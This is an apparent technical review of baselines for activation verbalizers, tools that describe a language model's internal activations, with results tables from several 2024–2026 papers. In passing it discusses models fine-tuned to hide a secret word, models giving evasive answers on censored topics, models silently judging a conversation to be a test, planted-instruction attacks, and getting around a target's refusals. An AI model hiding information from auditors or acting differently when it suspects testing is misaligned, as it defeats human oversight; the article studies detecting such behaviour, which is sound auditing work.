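# Baselines for activation verbalizers: linear probes, black-box prompting and SAE feature lookups

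## What activation verbalizers do and what a baseline can rule out

An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes the internal state of another language model, called the target model, in ordinary words. The target model handles text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which nobody can read directly. The verbalizer takes these activations as input and describes them or answers a question about them.

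Much of the interest in these tools comes from auditing, which aims to find out things about a model that its output does not show. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used a verbalizer in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, partly to look for conversations that the model took to be a test without saying so.

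A correct answer from a verbalizer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model and the answer may have been obvious from the target's input. Verbalizers therefore need to be compared with baselines, which are simpler methods that attempt the same task. If a baseline does as well, the verbalizer's success no longer shows any special insight into the target model.

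### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (often several thousand). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the position's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one token position and one layer, usually written $h_i^\ell$ for position $i$ and layer $\ell$.

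When an input ends with "United States", the vector at "States" reflects little more than that word in the earliest layers. A few layers later, it includes information from "United" and represents the country. Later layers may add facts about the country, such as that its currency is the dollar. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) shows this kind of process for "Alexander the Great". From earlier to later layers, the readout of the vector at the last token changed from "Great Britain" to "the Great Depression" and then to the king.

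Suppose someone takes the vector at "States" from a middle layer, gives it to a verbalizer and asks which currency the country uses. The verbalizer outputs "the dollar". The output would be the same whether the target model had already retrieved that fact and the vector held it, or the vector held only the country and the verbalizer supplied the currency.

### How an activation gets into the verbalizer

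Inside a language model, every token is represented as a vector, so a vector from elsewhere can take a token's place. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token. At a chosen layer, the experimenter's code replaces the placeholder's vector with the activation, or adds the activation to it, and the verbalizer then generates text as usual. If the verbalizer and the model that produced the activation have different vector lengths or come from different families, a learned mapping has to translate the activation for the verbalizer.

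Patchscopes does this without any training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues run the target model on a source prompt, take out one activation, optionally transform it, and patch it into a second prompt designed to make the model describe what the activation represents. One such prompt is a list of repetitions ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?") with the activation in place of the question mark. They note that the output shows what a model can decode from the activation, which may be more than the activation stores. The second prompt separates the activation from its original context, so no more information can enter from the source text, but the layers after the patch can still add information.

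Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) use a similar method in *SelfIE*. They put the activation where a message would be in the prompt and follow it with a request such as "Please repeat the previous message". They noticed that the model tends to keep writing once it has started, so if it produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contributed only the mountain. They therefore apply a no-activation baseline to each generated word, scoring it by its probability with the activation in place minus its probability without it, given the same prompt and preceding words.

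A model that has never seen activations as input can handle them badly, so the next design trains the model on them. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gave its name to the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. Its method of fine-tuning a model for this task is called Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Each training example pairs activations with a question and its answer. The activations come from a prompt written to induce a known trait. In one example, the prompt gives an instruction to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", the question asks how the assistant writes its replies, and the correct answer describes a self-assured tone. Researchers often use "LatentQA" for this dataset as well as for the task.

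Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the task and widened the training. An Activation Oracle (AO) is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that has learned from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are the LatentQA questions about system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Others are yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. The rest are context prediction, in which the oracle gets the activations of up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. At use, the prompt states the layer, holds one placeholder per activation, and then asks the question: "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the code changes the vector $h$ at each placeholder by adding the matching activation $v$:

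$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The double bars stand for the length (norm) of a vector. Dividing $v$ by its own length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\|h\|$ makes it as long as $h$, the vector already there. Activations from different layers, and differences between the activations of two models, are therefore added at the same strength without calibration. This scaling removes the original length of $v$ from the oracle's input, while a classifier trained on the raw vector can use it. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to the existing vector instead of overwriting it because overwriting made the norms grow excessively during training. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, kept the formula but doubled the added term, for a small gain.

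All of this training depends on questions whose answers somebody already knows. Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs), the design of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, need no such answers. An NLA consists of two models. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of a token's initial vector and writes a description $z$; the reconstructor reads only $z$ and has to rebuild $h$. Training minimizes the average squared reconstruction error:

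$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

The activation reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. Both first train on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, because without this step the verbalizer produced nonsense. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The trained NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

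However, a description can score well without giving insight into the target. The reconstructor has the same architecture as the target's early layers and starts from the target's weights, so in principle it could compute much the same activation from a description that only quoted the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report confabulation, in which descriptions fit the theme of the input but contain false specifics.

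The names "SelfIE" and "LIT" each cover a range of set-ups. For SelfIE, Chen and colleagues overwrote five placeholders at layer 3, whereas *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) re-implements the method at block 1 of the decoder. The 2026 paper also gives LIT a single activation from the last token, although LIT normally receives one from every input token. Anyone who reports a number for either method should state which layer the activations came from, where they were inserted, and how many were used.

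### The baselines

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations labelled for one property. It computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For a yes/no property, $Wh$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. A common score for comparing classifiers is the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5.

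Black-box prompting uses only a model's text input and output, and it takes two forms. In the text-only baseline, a model gets the target model's input text and the question but no activations. In the other form, the experimenter questions the target model directly about its knowledge or anything it hides.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. SAE feature lookup means listing the features most active on an activation and reading their stored labels or the example texts that activate them most.

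Probes and feature lookups are white-box methods because, like verbalizers, they use the model's internals. A probe needs labels, so someone must already have thought of the property it tests for. A lookup doesn't require guessing the property in advance, but it needs an SAE trained for the right model and layer.

### Rival explanations for a correct answer

The verbalizer in the example may have answered "the dollar" because that answer followed from the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information accessible from a model's internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. The dollar is not privileged in this sense, because anyone with the text can work it out.

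A verbalizer doesn't see the input text, but activations often carry enough information to rebuild it roughly, and the verbalizer can then answer from the rebuilt text. This is called text inversion, and context prediction trains Activation Oracles to do it. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes a case in which the words "modular arithmetic" occur shortly before a model changes course in its reasoning, and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle may have detected the uncertainty, or it may have recovered two nearby words and built a plausible sentence around them.

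A correct answer can also come from the verbalizer's own knowledge. An AO starts out as a copy of its target and shares nearly all its facts, so it can name the right currency even if the activation conveys only "United States". If the question is leading and the subject is well known, it can answer correctly without any information from the activation. Usually the text and the verbalizer's knowledge both contribute, with the text supplying the country and the verbalizer the currency. A text-only baseline on the same model reproduces both at once, so separating them takes another experiment, such as running the verbalizer on the question with no activation or using a target whose facts differ from the verbalizer's.

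In the remaining explanations, the information does come from the target model, but a simpler method could have extracted it without a verbalizer. A linear classifier might have been able to read the currency from the activations. A feature labelled "US dollar" might have been among the most active in an existing SAE. The target model might also have answered "dollar" if asked.

| Rival explanation | Baseline that tests it | Claim that fails if the baseline does as well |
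|---|---|---|
| The answer was in the input text or followed from it | A model that gets the text and the question but no activations; for text inversion, a model that answers from text reconstructed from the activations | The verbalizer conveys privileged information |
| The answer came from the verbalizer's own knowledge | The same verbalizer without activations, or with a target whose facts differ from its own | The answer shows what the target model knows |
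| A linear classifier would have found it | A linear probe on the same activations | Reading this property takes a verbalizer |
| An existing feature dictionary already listed it | SAE feature lookup on the same activations | The verbalizer finds what existing white-box tools miss |
| The model would have said it when asked | Direct questions to the target, including attempts to get around a refusal | Finding this out takes access to the model's internals |

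"Fails" here means that this particular test no longer supports the claim. If a text-only model matches the verbalizer, the test cannot show whether the verbalizer relied on the text. If the verbalizer beats the text-only model, the result rules out that explanation only to the extent that the text-only model was a strong baseline. The verbalizer may still be repeating information that a probe could extract with less compute.

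The design of some tests rules out one explanation for a verbalizer's correct answer. Karvonen and colleagues use models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The prompt does not contain the word, so the verbalizer cannot have copied it from there. A linear probe, SAE feature lookup or more skilful black-box prompting might still recover the word, so those baselines remain to be tried.

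### What a result can be evidence for

Papers on verbalizers tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that some information is in the activation, that the verbalizer reveals what the target model knows or computes, and that the verbalizer is worth using instead of a simpler tool.

Whether information counts as being "in the activation" depends on how much computation the decoder may do. If a verbalizer can rebuild the input text, then whatever a strong model could infer from that text is also computable from the activation. By that standard, a vector that encodes "United States" also contains the dollar, the national anthem and the number of senators. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about complex probes, whose success may show only that a property is computable from the activation and not that the activation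 encodes it. A linear probe computes very little by itself, so its success is better evidence that the activation encodes the property. A strong probe result therefore supports the claim that the information is there, but it also removes a reason to use the verbalizer. A verbalizer's failure to mention a concept does not refute that claim. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle can fail to put a concept into words even when the concept is present and linearly decodable.

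The claim that verbalizers reveal what the target model knows or computes makes them attractive to auditors. It requires the answer to come from the target, so the text-only, inversion and no-activation baselines all bear on it. But passing these baselines doesn't show that the target uses the information, because an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, as Barez and colleagues note. No baseline can show this use. Testing for it requires removing or changing the information and checking whether the model's output changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. They edited an NLA description so that the planned rhyme was "mouse" instead of "rabbit", converted the edit back into a change to the activation, and got the new rhyme in roughly half of the attempts.

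The claim that a verbalizer is worth using instead of a simpler tool is a practical one, and it can be true or false regardless of whether the other two claims hold. Karvonen and colleagues report that an AO could detect hallucinations from a single activation, but they concede that simple prompting also worked well. A verbalizer that performs worse than a probe may still be useful, because nobody can train a probe for a property they haven't thought of. But if the verbalizer is used to suggest what to look for, it should be compared with other methods that need no prior guess, such as SAE feature lookup or reading what the model wrote. Bauer and colleagues recommend AOs for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but add that in many settings reading the model's written reasoning gives the same insight.

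## Answering from the text alone: direct prompting and reconstructed input

The text-only baseline is the easiest to run because it requires no training and no access to the target's internals. The experimenter gives the same language model the verbalizer's question and the target's input text, then scores its answers and the verbalizer's by the same rule.

To test for text inversion, the experimenter first turns the activations back into text and then asks the question about that text. Write $x$ for the input text, $h$ for its activations, $q$ for the question, $V$ for the model that answers, and $R$ for a model that reconstructs text from activations:

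$$\text{verbalizer: } V(h, q) \qquad \text{text only: } V(x, q) \qquad \text{reconstruction: } V(R(h), q)$$

Any gap between the two text-based scores comes from what the reconstruction lost or changed.

### Six tasks that the text already answers

Li and colleagues ran both versions on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In the main experiments, each model served as its own verbalizer. The questions came from the feature extraction task, which earlier work on Patchscopes and LIT had also used. Each item is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United States, currency, dollar). The target model reads text that mentions the subject, such as "released in the United States on May 2, 2003", and the answering model has to name the object. An answer counts as correct if the object appears in its first 20 tokens, ignoring capitalization.

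LIT receives the activations of all input tokens from one layer and gives one answer. Patchscopes receives only the last token's activation. Li and colleagues insert that activation at each layer of the verbalizer in turn and count a success if any of the outputs contains the object. Both scores are averages over source layers 1 to 15, because an early trial with all of Llama's layers gave worse results. The text-only baseline is zero-shot, so the model gets no worked examples or further training.

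| Task (examples) | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency (128) | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food and country (36) | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position (1,344) | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport (1,088) | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
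| Product's company (864) | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation (176) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the text-only model ties with LIT on Llama and beats it on Ministral. Patchscopes is far behind on both. Li and colleagues write in their caption that neither verbalization method outperforms the baseline, which is true of the averages but not of every task. On Llama, LIT beats the text-only model by 7 points on athletes' positions and by 8 on their sports. On Ministral, it leads by 2 points on positions. All three differences are statistically significant by McNemar's test, which uses only the items that exactly one of the two methods got right.

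The average gives each task equal weight, although the two athlete tasks supply two thirds of the examples and another task has just 36. If each example counted equally instead, LIT would lead on Llama, with about 0.71 against 0.66 for the text-only model. The text-only model would still lead on Ministral, with about 0.69 against 0.66 for LIT.

The 20-token limit may explain part of LIT's lead. LIT learns from its training data to answer briefly, while a chat model without that training often begins with a full sentence and can run out of tokens before answering. Li and colleagues acknowledge this handicap for models that answer from text. Asking the text-only model for a short answer, or allowing it more tokens, would show how much of the lead remains.

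The Patchscopes scores are not stable to two decimal places. When Li and colleagues reran the method with the calls in sequence instead of in parallel on several GPUs, the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. The score for athletes' sports rose to 0.86, above the text-only model's 0.76.

Li and colleagues argue that the verbalizers should have beaten the text-only model if they were using privileged information. But these tasks were unlikely to produce such a lead. Since the verbalizer and the target are copies of one model, the text-only model computes much the same activations as it reads the sentence and can use them in its answer. Access to activations helps the verbalizer only if they contain something the model leaves out when asked directly, and nothing prevents a model from naming a country's currency. The tie therefore shows that feature extraction is a poor test of verbalizers,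 but leaves open whether they can convey privileged information.

A verbalizer from another model family would at least not share the target's weights. Li and colleagues tried this by training Ministral to read Llama's activations with LIT. Accuracy on currencies fell from 0.79 to 0.00 and did not exceed 0.20 on any task, so the set-up performed too poorly to test anything else.

### Answering from reconstructed text

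For the reconstruction experiment, Li and colleagues trained three inverters, which are models that reproduce a text from its activations. They trained them on layer 15 activations from 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, a collection of web text. One inverter, a fine-tuned Llama, received the activations of all tokens, as LIT does. The other two received only the last token's activation, as Patchscopes does. One of these was also a Llama, and the other was T5-Base, a much smaller model with a separate encoder and decoder.

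Given all activations, the inverter reproduced the feature-extraction texts almost word for word, although it had not trained on them. It had a BLEU score of 95, where BLEU measures overlap in short word sequences and identical texts score 100. Given a single activation, T5-Base scored 13 and Llama scored 6. The single-activation reconstructions keep the sentence structure but lose specifics. T5-Base changed the date in "released in the United States on May 2, 2003" but kept the country, so a question about the currency can still be answered. In another text, it changed the siblings Percy and Eric Snow to Michael and Joe Swan, losing the name that a question about the athlete depends on.

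A second model, the reader, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. Li and colleagues used two readers. One was the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama. The other was a Llama that they had fine-tuned on the LatentQA questions with text in place of activations. The scores for the inverter that received all activations are:

| Task | LIT at layer 15 | Reconstructed text, ordinary reader | Reconstructed text, fine-tuned reader |
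|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Food and country | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Athlete's position | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Product's company | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Star's constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Li and colleagues' results only partly support their statement that inversion "always outperforms activation verbalization" when both methods use layer 15. The statement is false for LIT, which beats both readers on athletes' positions and sports, and on sports more than doubles the fine-tuned reader's score. With Ministral, LIT at layer 15 also beats both readers on positions, at 0.60 against 0.55 for the better one. The statement holds almost everywhere for Patchscopes when it inserts its activation at only one layer of the verbalizer. Patchscopes then scores between 0.06 and 0.16, and reconstruction scores lower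 only on constellations, by one point.

The results still support a weaker claim, that the activations contain enough of the input to reach LIT's overall level of performance. The ordinary reader averages 0.64 with reconstructed text, the same as with the original text, while LIT at layer 15 averages 0.61. The experiment shows that LIT could work by reconstructing the text, but not that it does. It also doesn't explain LIT's lead on the athlete tasks, which can't be due to lost words because the reconstruction was nearly perfect.

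When reconstruction reaches a BLEU score of 95, the reconstruction baseline is almost the same experiment as the text-only baseline, so an auditor who has the input text gains little by running both. Reconstruction is more informative when the verbalizer receives a single activation, because the full text then contains much that the activation may have lost. From one activation, T5-Base and the ordinary reader scored 0.44 on currencies, compared with 0.31 for Patchscopes with all its attempts, and 0.49 on athletes' sports, compared with 0.73 for Patchscopes. A rough reconstruction therefore accounts for some, but not all, of what Patchscopes finds.

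*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses this control as a standalone method. An inverter receives the last token's activation for a text of at most 64 tokens and reconstructs the text without seeing any question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then answers two questions from the reconstruction, one about the gist of the text and one about a detail. After ordinary training on reconstruction, a Llama inverter scored 0.458 on Llama activations, compared with 0.423 for an Activation Oracle and 0.475 for a LatentQA-trained verbalizer.

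The next step was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of its own outputs to favour the better one. A reconstruction counted as better if it let Qwen3-32B answer more accurately and matched more of the original's names and numbers. DPO raised the score of a small inverter, Qwen3-4B, from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best verbalizer in the comparison. The result also shows that a model from another family can decode Llama's activations if a trained adapter translates them.

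Qwen3-32B supplied both the training reward and the final scores, which favours the inverter. In 37% of this inverter's outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repetitions. But on a new set of harmful requests scored by GPT-4.1-mini, a Llama inverter trained in the same way also identified the intent better than any verbalizer, scoring 0.77 against 0.66 for the best one. Since all these questions concern the input text, they measure only how much of that text each method recovers from one activation. Verbalizers trained on questions about activations recovered less of it than a model that reconstructs the text and passes it to another model.

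### Giving the text-only model a fair chance

A text-only model can lose to an activation verbalizer simply because it gets too little text. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested whether an Activation Oracle can tell why a reasoning model is about to backtrack (recheck or abandon a step in its written reasoning). A text-only model that saw only the few tokens whose activations the oracle received, often little more than "Wait", answered 0 of 181 questions correctly. When it also saw the user's prompt, it answered 51 correctly.

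A baseline that sees only the probed tokens is too weak to support a claim about privileged information. An activation at "Wait" can carry information from all the preceding text, almost none of which can be recovered from the word alone. The same problem affects two results that favour the oracle. In a multiple-choice version of the backtracking test, the oracle answered 66% of 15 questions correctly, against 47% for a model given only the probed tokens, a difference of about three questions. The oracle was also much better at naming the tokens that preceded the probed ones, but a text-only model with the full context could have copied those from its prompt.

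For questions about a model's reasoning, the text-only model should therefore get everything the target had read and written up to that point. Bauer and colleagues did this for backtracking with Qwen3-8B. The original Activation Oracle matched the full-text baseline with about 20 activations and beat it with 50, but its answers with 50 still averaged only 2.10 out of 5 for correctness. The same baseline applies when a verbalizer reports that a model suspects it is being tested, since the conversation may look like a test to any reader.

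Sometimes a transcript is enough to detect that the target is withholding information. Jakkli and colleagues applied an Activation Oracle to Qwen3 models that give false or evasive answers about topics censored in China. They asked three questions on each of three topics. With activations, the oracle detected the censorship in five of the nine cases. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript also detected it in five, and on two of the topics it gave more detail about what the target had left out.

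An Activation Oracle has also been trained to answer questions about activations, while the text-only model in most comparisons has had no equivalent training. To remove this difference, researchers can train a second copy of the target model on the same questions and answers, with the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues describe such a control, in which the model receives the whole context up to the point in question. Because it is a copy of the target, it can compute the same activations internally and learn to use them. If it matches the oracle, then the oracle's advantage over an untrained text reader came from the training.

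Bauer and colleagues ran this control once, early in their project, and found similar performance. They were too unsure of the run to present it as strong evidence, and they give no scores. The result is a reason to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't establish that text-only training performs as well as an oracle.

Li and colleagues' fine-tuned reader is the closest published equivalent to a trained text-only baseline, though it answered from reconstructed text. It beat LIT at layer 15 on three of the six tasks and lost on the other three. It did worse than the ordinary reader, which wasn't fine-tuned, on five of the six. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a text-only model, perhaps because the LatentQA training questions differ too much from the test questions. A comparison should include text-only models with and without fine-tuning and use the stronger one as the baseline.

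### Designing tasks that the text cannot answer

An experimenter can choose questions that the text should not help answer, instead of measuring how much it helps. One way is to take activations from the same string of tokens after different earlier text. AObench, the evaluation suite for Activation Oracles that Bauer and colleagues released, does this in a test called "Not Just Reading Tokens", which scores the oracle on whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. An oracle that recovers only the tokens at the probed positions will give the same answer each time.

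Jakkli and colleagues built a stricter version with 25 pairs of problems, each pairing a complete problem with one that lacked a fact needed to solve it. They took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning on the complete problems and inserted the exact tokens into its reasoning on the matching incomplete ones. They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. It gave the same answer for both problems in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time for the complete problems and 57% for the incomplete ones, and it never identified what was missing.

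The oracle may have failed because it did not use a difference in the activations, or because the activations at those neutral phrases did not encode the missing fact. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the task for AObench, concede that the information may be impossible to extract. A failure on this kind of task should count against the verbalizer only if there is independent evidence that the activations differ in the relevant way.

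A success is also ambiguous because activations carry information from earlier tokens, so an oracle could tell two contexts apart by reconstructing some of the earlier text. A text-only model given the full context would also pass, since the contexts differ. Probing identical tokens therefore rules out answers based on those tokens alone, but not answers based on the full text.

To rule out the text as the source of a verbalizer's answer, the experimenter has to keep all of the text fixed and change the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues did this in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), using secret-word models like those in the tests of Karvonen and colleagues. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four base models, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow", and ran the same prompts through all of them. None of the prompts contain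 these words. The verbalizers were NLAs trained on the original base models.

Where the text was identical across versions, the version's own word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of positions, and one of the other words appeared at no more than 2.8%. Reconstructing the prompt cannot explain this difference, because the same text would lead to the same answer for all three versions. Torrielli and colleagues tested only three words, and the models' training had centred on those words, so the result may not extend to subtler differences between models.

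Li and colleagues' PersonaQA likewise changes the target model by teaching it facts about invented people. Changing the activations directly has the same advantage. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept "pirate" to a model's activations at low strength, which left the generated text almost unchanged. The oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea", while a language model that read only the output did not detect the change. The oracle clearly outperformed the text-only reader here, but the test used one artificial vector with an easily recognisable theme.

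Another approach is to ask about text that the model has not yet written. Bauer and colleagues used this approach to build a conversational dataset that replaces LatentQA in the training of Activation Oracles. They objected that LatentQA's questions are about specifics of a user's prompt, which encourages text inversion, and that the answers are often hard to find in the activations, which encourages guessing. For the new dataset, they gave another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a chain of thought, which is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They instructed it to split the reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations.

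Replacing only LatentQA with this dataset raised the chance-adjusted AObench score, averaged over three training runs, from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest gain from any single change to the training. In the conference abstract, Bauer and colleagues call the two principles behind their training data "solvability" and "targetedness".

The gain shows that the questions make better training data, but it doesn't show that they can't be answered from the text. Claude had to judge this from the text alone. A text-only model can check each question, as Bauer and colleagues recommend for evaluations. A stronger black-box baseline for this design is to let the target model continue from the first part several times and then answer from the continuations. If most of them contain the answer, the information was available without looking inside the model.

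The result of an arithmetic problem is a third kind of answer that is missing from the text. Jakkli and colleagues gave the target model arithmetic problems to solve without written reasoning and asked the oracle which number the model was about to produce. The oracle repeatedly answered "10" or "12", whether the correct result was 138 or −8369. They caution that the correct number might have ranked high among the oracle's alternatives, which they did not check rigorously.

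### Editing the reasoning before a backtrack

Jakkli and colleagues combined several of these controls in a larger study of backtracking. They generated 2,000 pieces of reasoning with Qwen3-32B on arithmetic problems and collected 2,300 points where the model changed course for reasons that were not obvious from the preceding text. The oracle received activations from a few tokens around each point, and a grader rated about 230 of its outputs (10%) as specific and correct. The researchers then removed the cases in which a language model could give the right answer from the preceding text alone. This eliminated more than half of the oracle's successes, leaving about 100.

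To test whether the oracle was tracking the model's reasons, they edited the reasoning in cases where the oracle had been right. Each edit changed the mistake or consideration that led to the backtrack but left the probed tokens unchanged. In one example, where the probed tokens were ". Wait,", the model had just confirmed that 17 × 23 = 391 by writing the product as (20 − 3)(20 + 3), and the oracle answered that the model was exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, the model had checked only the last digit of the result, and the oracle answered that the model was uncertain about the accuracy beyond the last digit.

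Of 15 edited cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in 8, kept its old answer in 5, and changed to a wrong answer in 2. In all 8 correct cases, it restated a keyword from just before the probed tokens. In the multiplication example, the edited text ends with a remark that the check covers only "the units digit".

The 8 updates show that the oracle's answers depended on the activations, because nothing else in its input had changed. They don't distinguish reading the model's reason for backtracking from recovering the last few words. The two often coincide in ordinary reasoning, since a model tends to reconsider whatever it has just written. An edit that places the new reason many tokens before the probe, with unrelated text in between, would separate them better. The sample of 15 cases is small, and it is also selected, because many other edits stopped the backtracking or led to an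 unrelated reason. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that future evaluations routinely include tasks that control for text inversion.

### Whether one particular activation holds the information

Bauer and colleagues argue that if a text-only model matched an oracle everywhere, the oracle would be no more useful than text for monitoring a model's behaviour, but it would still be interesting to know whether "this specific activation" contains a piece of information. A text-only model can show that the text implies the dollar, but not at which layer or token that information appears in the target's activations.

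*Faithful Activation Verbalization* tested models on questions about one-sentence clinical summaries. Given the original text, the answering model named every patient correctly, but no method working from the last token's activation got more than 9% of the names right. When a method that starts from the activation misses a name, this can suggest that the activation lost it, though it may only mean that the decoder is weak. The text baseline can't reveal such a loss because it never uses the activation.

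A correct answer from a verbalizer also doesn't establish that the target had already retrieved the fact, as Li and colleagues' feature-extraction results show. If LIT were reading out facts the target had retrieved, its accuracy should be low for the first layers, where an activation reflects little beyond its own token. Its average accuracy over layers 1 to 15 should then be clearly below its accuracy at layer 15. On Llama, the two scores differ by no more than two points on five tasks, and on the sixth, which has only 36 examples, the average is higher. The inverter also did about as well at layer 7 as at layer 15. Most likely, the activations supplied the subject at every depth and the verbalizer looked up the fact.

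Comparing token positions is also informative, but it has the same limitation. Torrielli and colleagues studied transcripts that contained a planted instruction, a common form of attack on language models. They found that NLA descriptions mentioned the attack 13 to 66 times more often for tokens inside the planted text than for tokens outside it. The descriptions clearly depend on which activation the verbalizer receives, but a text-only model that read the same passage could also mention the attack where its words appear.

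A claim about a particular activation therefore needs a comparison with a second activation that should lack the information. An activation from earlier in the text is an easy choice, because a language model's activations can't depend on later tokens. If a verbalizer names the dollar from an activation that precedes any mention of the United States, the answer did not come from those words. Layers allow a similar check when there is separate evidence of where the target model retrieves the fact. The verbalizer's accuracy should rise at that depth, while the text-only score stays the same.

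## Checking whether the answer comes from the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer can produce an answer such as "the dollar" from its own training, and a text-only baseline on the same model can't detect this. Experimenters can test for it by giving the target model and the verbalizer different knowledge. If they fine-tune only the target on facts the verbalizer has never seen, a correct answer must come from the activations or a lucky guess. In the reverse design, they teach the facts only to the verbalizer, and its score measures how often it correctly states facts the target doesn't know.

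### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built the PersonaQA dataset for this purpose. It describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, and the target model was trained on these texts. At test time, the target receives only "My name is Mohammad Aziz", which includes none of the attributes, and the verbalizer has to complete a phrase such as "The favorite food of".

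The dataset comes in three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled keeps the names but redistributes the attributes, which makes him a Frenchman who likes skiing. PersonaQA-Fantasy invents everything: Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. These are the results for Llama:

| Version and method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
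|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Original: Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original: LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled: text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled: Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled: LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
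| Fantasy: all three methods | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT names the country that a person's name suggests, regardless of what the target has learned about that person. On the original version, it names the country twice as often as the text-only model, which could be mistaken for a sign of privileged information. On the shuffled version, its score falls from 0.72 to 0.03. When Li and colleagues scored its answers about the shuffled target against the original, unshuffled attributes, LIT got 94% of the countries right.

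The Ministral result shows why a text-only baseline is not enough on its own. On the original version, LIT named every country correctly, while the text-only model named 3%, mostly because it refused to answer or exceeded the 20-token limit. That comparison alone would suggest a 97-point advantage for reading activations, but LIT scored 0.01 after shuffling.

Patchscopes keeps some of its accuracy on shuffled sports and games, but it gets one attempt per layer of the verbalizer. When Li and colleagues gave a text-only Llama the same number of attempts, it scored 0.19 on both, while Patchscopes scored 0.24 and 0.27. There are few well-known sports and board games, so repeated guesses often include the right one.

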